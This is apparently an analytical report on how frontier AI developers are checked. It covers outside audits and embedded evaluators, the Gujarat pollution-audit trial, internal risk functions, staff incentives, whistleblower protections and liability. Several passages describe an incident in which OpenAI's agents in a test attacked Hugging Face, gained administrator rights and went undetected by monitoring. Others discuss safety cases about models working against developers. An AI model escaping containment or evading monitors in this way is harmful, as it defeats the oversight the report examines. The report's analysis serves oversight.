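OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Keeping it separate from the document that covers legal requirements makes some sense. If OpenAI could be fined for breaking any promise it made, its lawyers might insist on deleting the ambitious ones. With two documents, the public can at least still read the stronger promises and criticise OpenAI if it breaks them.

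In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and some critics claimed that the release broke California's AI safety laws. The narrower document came three months later, which gave critics another reason for suspicion. OpenAI may have written it to reduce its legal exposure, but it also had to meet new legal requirements in two jurisdictions and would have needed to show how it met them anyway.

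California's November lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face relies on other state laws, so it may not settle what counts as breaking a framework. That question will soon matter in New York, which has passed a law that also requires large developers to publish frameworks and put them into practice.

A company can also avoid violating its framework by changing it first. OpenAI promises to publish any material change to the California document, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. It must present the change to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the document doesn't require the committee's approval. OpenAI could therefore weaken a safeguard, act on the change, and explain it to the public up to 30 days later.

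## Outside checks and what makes them believable

A company that publishes a safety framework usually also judges whether it has complied. An outside check can give customers, investors and regulators better evidence than the company's word. But if the company can influence the check, the result may only make a false claim more convincing.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, is an evaluation. An audit checks whether a company did what it promised or what a standard requires. An auditor at OpenAI in June might have asked whether anyone was monitoring ExploitGym and who had the authority to stop it.

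Outsiders can evaluate a model well without learning anything about its containment. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, on June 26. On the same day, agents in OpenAI's research network gained administrator rights over a shared server. METR had accessed the model through an API, which let it send requests from outside but not see OpenAI's own network.

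OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that provide evidence about their capabilities and safeguards. This definition leaves out much of what an auditor would want to know, such as how quickly staff respond to an alert. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices as a whole, including its internal use of models.

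Assurance is evidence, from someone outside the company, that a safety claim is true. Its strength depends largely on how often a company with poor containment would get a good report. Suppose an investor thinks a developer's sandboxes are equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an auditor always passes sound ones. If the auditor also passes 10% of unsound ones, a pass raises the investor's confidence from 50% to 91%. If the auditor passes 80% of unsound ones, a pass raises it only to 56%.

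A company has much less reason than the public to pay for the stricter auditor. In the first worked example, a developer that wrongly put its risk without safeguards at 2% would build no safeguards. If an auditor convinced it that the true figure was 10%, it would build basic ones, saving an expected $10 million for itself and $550 million for society. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore pay at most $10 million for an accurate audit, and it might prefer a lenient auditor whose report reassured its customers.

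### Five conditions

A good report is strong evidence only if the checker could and would have written a bad one. For a check to be believable and to change anything, it needs:

- Independence, so that the checker does not lose income, future work or access by reporting bad news.
- Access to whatever would show that a claim is false, including internal tests, security alerts and the staff involved.
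- The skill to understand that evidence.
- Freedom to publish the findings without the company's approval.
- A consequence if the company fails, such as a blocked release or a fine.

Each condition is of limited use without the others. Even if skilled evaluators have full access, the public learns little from their report if the company edits it. A frank report also changes little if nobody has to respond to it.

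Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to meet most of these conditions. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a developer could not shop around for a lenient one. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or use an AI system to summarise what the company cannot hand over. The public would get the report without trade secrets, while the board, the executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

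The unredacted version of an audit could be particularly useful to the bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic, because it would give them a source of information independent of the companies' managers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no known staff of its own, and Anthropic's trustees can request information only if they know what to ask for.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who picks and pays the checker comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must send the state's regulator a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this for some plants in a two-year randomised trial (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

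Under the existing system, audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. At most plants, that was less than the cost of taking all the measurements properly, so auditors were evidently skipping some.

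The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half got four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated some of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
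- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because the regulator was unlikely to look at them closely. The four changes made such false reports 80% less likely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that could not dismiss them, so the improvement came from the new incentives rather than from better auditors.

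The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution partly because the regulator was willing to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show what central payment would have achieved alone. They found weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

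### How far the trial carries over to AI

AI companies have the same kind of influence over their evaluators that the plants had over theirs, even when they don't pay for the evaluations. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But developers give it free use of their models and access to confidential information, and could withdraw both. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, thinks evaluators know that this access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

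METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged this kind of pressure. They said their report on the July attack was drafted, edited and redacted partly with a risk in mind, that of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by its findings and said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions except the confidential information that OpenAI redacted.

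Gujarat's remedy is harder to copy for AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney a week later, but no instrument measures containment, and two good evaluators may disagree because they tried different attacks. Gujarat also had a legal limit to compare readings with, enough certified auditors to assign them at random, and a regulator that could close a plant. Few organisations have the skill to evaluate a frontier AI developer, and those that do mostly work by invitation.

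Regulators might still be able to test evaluators without warning. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Similarly, a regulator could hide a known flaw in a developer's test environment and see whether the evaluator finds and discloses it. The developer would have to cooperate, and someone would have to make sure that a real agent could not use the flaw to escape.

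### Assurance levels and safety cases

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company provides and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less for granted and look at the whole organisation.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

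An AAL-1 audit could reach accurate conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol and still miss an unmonitored test in another part of OpenAI. An AAL-2 audit would be more likely to find that test. But no audit can yet reach AAL-4, so a determined company might still deceive any auditor.

Conclusions about AI also go out of date quickly, so the paper recommends listing the assumptions behind each one and letting it lapse when they stop being true. In a pilot that ended on August 11, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the test, and had changed it by the time the public summary appeared on October 22.

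The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI companies, and Trout, whose company underwrites AI risks. Some of them could gain work or influence if audits became standard, but they also know the practical problems better than most people do. The paper does not claim that every contributor agrees with all of it.

A safety case breaks a broad claim of safety into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so an auditor has something specific to test. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI has this form. It will assess whether training avoided rewarding models for working against their developers, whether hard tests fail to provoke such behaviour, whether models have never attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Suppose Apollo becomes 95% sure of each claim and its doubts are independent. If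 the case needs all four claims to be true, it is only about 81% likely to hold. It is more likely to hold if good monitors can make up for a failure elsewhere. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the case depends on all four claims before combining the evidence for them.

### The argument over publication

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in an essay on slowing AI development that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

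The companies were less generous in private negotiations. As late as October 5, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. By October 8, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

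Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was only redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

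AI companies have secrets to protect, and outsiders can be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But evidence about a model's risks often overlaps with evidence about how the company built it, so a company with a broad right to protect secrets can also use it to hide bad news.

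### Two embedded schemes

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. According to CNA, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. A month later, OpenAI announced a scheme that gives four organisations separate assignments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The organisations' terms differ, and Apollo has disclosed its terms in the most detail.

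| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluators? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| People and time | Six METR staff | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Agreed models, data and questions; no access to internal Slack messages |
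| Contact with staff | METR asked for private interviews | Apollo: employees on an approved list |
| Redactions | Narrow, and METR can challenge them publicly | Apollo: confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the company veto findings? | No, for findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo: no, but findings based on interviews need confirmation |
| Duty to act on findings | None reported | None reported |

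Anthropic's terms for other evaluators are less open. It is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval but must accept redactions, which they can challenge in public. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

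METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can choose its own methods within that run. Transluce, a research organisation, will judge whether OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour after training are good enough. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct models during training.

If OpenAI refuses to formally confirm what an employee has told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can therefore publish an unfavourable conclusion but may have to leave out the evidence that would convince readers.

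### Objections to the OpenAI scheme

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the November scheme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

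That last rule could matter a great deal, because a worried employee may be the only person who can tell evaluators about a problem outside the models and periods they have agreed to study. The employee is unlikely to do so if the company has to hear about it first. Three researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected that the scheme made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to.

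thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them without being forced to, but considers the pilots too short and too limited. The blogger's most important objection is that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and promises. In other words, OpenAI has commissioned evaluations of its models and tests but no real audit of its conduct. Transluce might come closer in early 2027, when it hopes to see how test results affect decisions to release a model.

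OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed work on misbehaviour is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that this assessment would test whether the company's own systems can detect dangerous behaviour, which is close to the question that the July attack raised.

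Goodfire's independence is open to question for a different reason. Its assignment is to help improve OpenAI's models, and doing that well does not make it an outside judge of them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Still, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

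OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. It expects to deepen these relationships over time. These points are reasonable for a first attempt, and two months was not long to negotiate four contracts. But its reply doesn't explain why Anthropic could give METR wider access a month earlier.

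Anthropic's scheme is more promising on paper, but six people have to follow a company with 5,300 employees, and Anthropic can choose a different evaluator in future. The six could read security alerts that the trustees never see, but only if their actual access matches the announcement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has said that its report will describe its scope, its access and the limits of its work, so readers will be able to compare what Anthropic promised with what METR received.

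### What outside checks have found

As of November 5, METR had listed no report from its embedded work at Anthropic among its publications, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI cannot end before March 2027. But evaluators have published findings under earlier arrangements.

In the most critical outside review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that speeds up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and argued that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

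After this review, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report and became the company's first evaluator with employee-like access. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep working with it. However, Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so dismissing a well-known critic would have hurt its reputation more than it might hurt another developer's.

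METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed several developers together and was not tied to any model release. It examined whether the developers' internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without people's knowledge or permission. Regular assessments of this kind would be more likely than tests of finished products to reveal dangers in internal use.

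The pilot inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 found practical weaknesses, including the gap in monitoring described earlier. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied both on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The exercise shows that outsiders can find flaws a company's own staff have missed, but it gives the public much less assurance that OpenAI's unverified repairs worked.

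METR's largest published investigation examined the pace of AI research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Faster progress gives a company less time to prepare safeguards for each new model.

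Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, "We redacted a lot", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. He also said this work was separate from the embedded scheme.

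His safety argument is plausible, but it also suited a company that was about to list its shares. Readers cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest mattered more in redacting a particular passage. METR has sometimes helped with this problem. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the original text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. This gives readers a second judgment besides Anthropic's, though they still have to trust METR.

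The same investigation raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its safety framework for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. An outsider can thus see most of the evidence and reach a view, but the company still decides whether its own rule applies.

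### What laws add

Unlike voluntary schemes, governments can require developers to accept outside checks and penalise those that fail them. California's Senate Bill 53 penalises developers that break their own safety frameworks, but it does not require an outside audit.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm, and to give them enough access to do so. They can skip outside evaluation if a model is comparable to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they search properly and find no suitable evaluator. The code has some force because the EU can fine developers that break the AI Act, the law behind it. It is weakest on publication, since regulators see much more than the public does. The evaluators also test models, so their work shows less about whether staff respond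 to alerts.

Two California bills from 2025 focused on auditors. One of them, Assembly Bill 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would encourage auditors to be independent and skilled, because dishonest or incompetent ones would risk their reputations. But a register alone does not give anyone access to a developer or the right to publish findings.

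Senate Bill 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI and giving developers that qualified some protection from lawsuits. A developer that failed would lose that protection, so the check would have a consequence. But it would be hard to keep these bodies independent, because if several competed for developers' business, the most lenient might attract the most customers, just as plants in Gujarat could shop for a cheap and friendly auditor.

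Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes the more direct approach of requiring audits. This stops developers from avoiding scrutiny by inviting nobody, but it does not make the auditors independent. Gujarat also required audits, and a plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity. Auditors still filed many false reports when the plants chose and paid them. To copy the trial, a state would assign the auditors itself, pay them from a central fund and have someone else repeat part of their work.

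## Pay, staffing and dissent inside the company

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that stopping the ExploitGym test "was not required", according to OpenAI's own account, which Not For Private Gain quotes. Neither OpenAI's directors nor an outside evaluator decided whether the test should continue. A board that wants caution may not get it, because employees make decisions like this one, and their pay, promotions and deadlines mostly reward finishing work.

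### Why caution earns little credit

Someone who prevents an accident at a company rarely gets credit for it, because the accident never happens, while everyone there can see who released a model on time.

Suppose stopping a run to investigate an alert costs $1 million in idle machines and lost work, and one alert in 500 points to an escape that would cost the company $1 billion. Each stop prevents an expected loss of $2 million, so the company should stop the run every time. But an employee who does so will find no escape 499 times out of 500, and colleagues will remember the delays. OpenAI's newer rule, which makes pausing the default after a serious alert, helps because an employee who follows it doesn't have to defend the delay.

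The same pressure can affect how people read test results. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who build a model often also test it during training. They want to release it soon, so they may play down worrying results without realising it. A safety framework can add to the temptation if it gives everyone involved a reason to overrate the safeguards in order to avoid an expensive pause.

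Directors may never hear about the problem. Most work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Managers may do the same when they report to executives. Greg Brockman's December memo to OpenAI's staff stressed both revenue and safeguards, but managers can measure revenue much more easily than safeguards.

### Three lines of responsibility

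Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts this model to AI developers:

- **The team that owns the risk.** The people who build a product or run a project also manage its dangers.
- **A separate risk function.** Specialists in risk, law and compliance help that team and challenge its decisions.
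- **Internal audit.** Auditors who work for the company but not for its managers check the other two groups and report directly to the board.

A chief risk officer can tell directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate. Internal auditors also work at the company all year and know it better than outside evaluators do.

The model became popular after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation used it. But Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. In one small survey in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but their perceptions don't show whether accidents fell.

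Critics say that risk specialists often work too closely with the people chasing profits and lack the expertise to challenge them. The specialists may also not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. When several groups share responsibility, each may assume another is dealing with the problem. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where the warnings from May and June did not reach the leaders who handled the server crash.

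| | Separate risk function | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints | No public sign of one by 2024 |
| Anthropic | A senior executive responsible for risk | No public sign of one by 2024 |
| Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies | Yes, but mostly for business risks | Yes, but it often neglects AI's risks to society |

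The entries on internal audit and those on the large technology companies come from Schuett's two papers and may be out of date. Schuett found no sign of a board risk committee at the leading AI developers, but Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require an audit and risk committee of independent directors, in addition to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

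### Computing power and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured as of that July. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

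The promised 20% also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

Jan Leike, who led the team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said OpenAI should put much more effort into security, monitoring and other preparations for its next models, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The company's leaders replied that they were fine with delaying releases to meet their safety bar. OpenAI disbanded the team and divided its work among other groups.

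Sutskever left that month too, and Fortune (2024) lists three other members of OpenAI's safety staff who left that year. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in August that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

OpenAI kept reorganising. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and that the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving, and the company merged safety work into its research division. In August it split up the Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks.

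Disbanding a team doesn't necessarily end its work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* makes a case for the August change: warnings can get stuck in a central team, whereas specialists who work alongside the engineers can influence what they build. But those specialists may then answer to managers who want to release the product, and so lose some of the independence a separate risk team is supposed to have. Before the July attack, OpenAI lacked a way to get warnings to someone who would act, and moving specialists closer to the engineers doesn't provide one.

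Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers, a little under 3% of its staff, to safety and security work in August 2026, after its own containment failures. The effect depends on how long they stay and whether they have the right skills. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). There are no good public figures for either company's total safety spending, so it is hard to tell whether such reassignments keep pace with the growth of other work.

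### Shares

Employees who own shares have some financial reason to prevent serious accidents, but only to the extent that an accident would cost the company money.

In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs $1.26 billion in revenue and cuts the chance of a serious accident by three percentage points. Suppose the company is worth $2 trillion, an accident would cost it $20 billion, and its value changes by exactly the lost revenue and the expected accident losses. Anthropic's employees own an average of about $44 million in shares each. The delay would cost an employee with that much stock about $28,000 and save them about $13,000 in expected losses from an accident. They would be roughly $15,000 worse off, even though the delay prevents $3 billion of expected harm to society.

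An employee with $44 million in shares has little financial reason to oppose a delay that would cost them $15,000. The incentive is much stronger if they think the delay will let a rival take the lead, because they would lose $22 million if that halved the share price. Share wealth is therefore most likely to distort decisions when people believe the race is close.

Anthropic's rules on selling shares may help containment a little. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most employees can sell some of their stock at the listing and after the next results, but must then schedule sales in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days. This makes it harder for someone who learns about a serious escape to sell before the public finds out, and lets executives share sensitive information with staff more freely.

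### Bonuses for safety

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to pay bonuses for safety. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, about three-quarters of it in share awards and options. The breakdown of his pay in Financial Express lists nothing that depends on safety. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each. The full grant would be worth about $1.1 billion at the listing price of $83, so even a $1 million safety bonus would hardly change his incentives.

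Microsoft has tied executives' pay to security, which overlaps with containment. After hackers linked to China broke into its email service in 2023, the company based a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus for 2024 and received about $5.2 million, half of what he would otherwise have got. But his total pay rose to about $79 million, most of it in shares.

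Any improvement in security may have had little to do with pay, because Microsoft also put many more engineers on security at the time. The pollution trial in Gujarat provides some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy makes them more truthful, but a separate agency checked their readings in that trial.

Bonuses tied to safety statistics can reward the wrong thing. The drilling company Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people, because its overall injury statistics were good. An AI developer that paid managers for fewer reported escapes might get fewer reports without any drop in escapes. It would do better to reward things an auditor can check, such as how many tests have working monitors and how quickly staff respond to planted alerts.

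### Exit agreements and limits on publishing

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that included a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' shares. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that documents with his signature later surfaced. Todor Markov, a former researcher, concluded that Altman had lied to staff, in a sworn statement filed in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

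OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it dropped the terms. But the threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth, and few people would give up that much to be free to describe a weak safeguard.

Some employees also objected to limits on what they could publish while they worked there. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over research on the dangers of AI, which had a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish it. Fortune (2024) reported a milder complaint from Brundage that the limits had become increasingly restrictive. He consulted Altman on drafts of his farewell post and criticized the safety practices of AI companies in general.

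### The three dismissed researchers

In the autumn of 2026, shortly after promising to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI accused the three researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside evaluation group. It told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond that work, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

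The researchers dispute this:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Talking to METR was his job, he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.
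- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had kept access to the inbox from earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it. In the researchers' open letter, she says she clicked on the message by accident and told an executive.

In the letter, the fired researchers also say they contacted outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

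OpenAI had tolerated blunt criticism from the researchers for weeks. On September 11, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that it allowed him to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. That tolerance makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed them for their opinions alone. But the company has not said what information they mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules in work unrelated to safety.

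The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, choosing it as one of the four evaluators in November. But the dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators, even if they were justified, because staff who don't know exactly which rule the three broke can't be sure how to avoid breaking it.

*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, describes a similar case from 2024. OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, over alleged leaks. It was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

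### What California's law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

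METR is not on that list, so the law probably would not protect an employee just for giving it confidential information. The law also protects reports of danger only if the employee reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Someone who saw the agents' message board in May would have struggled to show this. An employee could more easily qualify for protection by reporting that the company had broken its own published safety framework, because breaking the framework also violates the law.

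The law also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to tell officers and directors about them at least once a quarter. This gives employees a route to the board, which Boeing's employees lacked. But only two months passed between the agents' first note in May and the attack in July, so a quarterly summary could have arrived too late. Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers, since auditors can take an urgent report straight to the board.

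### Do employees push for safety?

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after Altman's dismissal in 2023, which helped to reverse it. Safety researchers are a small minority, and when several of them left in 2024, OpenAI disbanded their team and kept releasing models. To force a delay, they would need support from the engineers who build the models. Many employees share the safety researchers' worries. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, although signing a letter takes much less commitment than resigning.

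Great wealth could make employees more or less willing to object. An employee with $44 million can afford to resign on principle. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that having so many multimillionaires at Anthropic would raise the "temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

Employees' choice of employer is only weak evidence that they care about safety. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Some may have moved because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but it was also a fast-growing company whose shares were likely to rise.

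Safety researchers have left Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026 and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew lawmakers' attention, so leaving can put outside pressure on a company. But it also removes someone who might have objected to the next risky test. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will be less likely to ask to stop a run.

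## Liability, fines and insurance

A company has more reason to stop a risky run if an accident would cost it more, whoever makes the decision. In the earlier worked example, the company chooses basic safeguards because it bears only $1 billion of a $10 billion loss. If it had to pay the full $10 billion, full safeguards would be its cheapest option. No official would have to work out which safeguards the company needs, and the company probably knows its own systems better than any official could.

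### Negligence, strict liability and public nuisance

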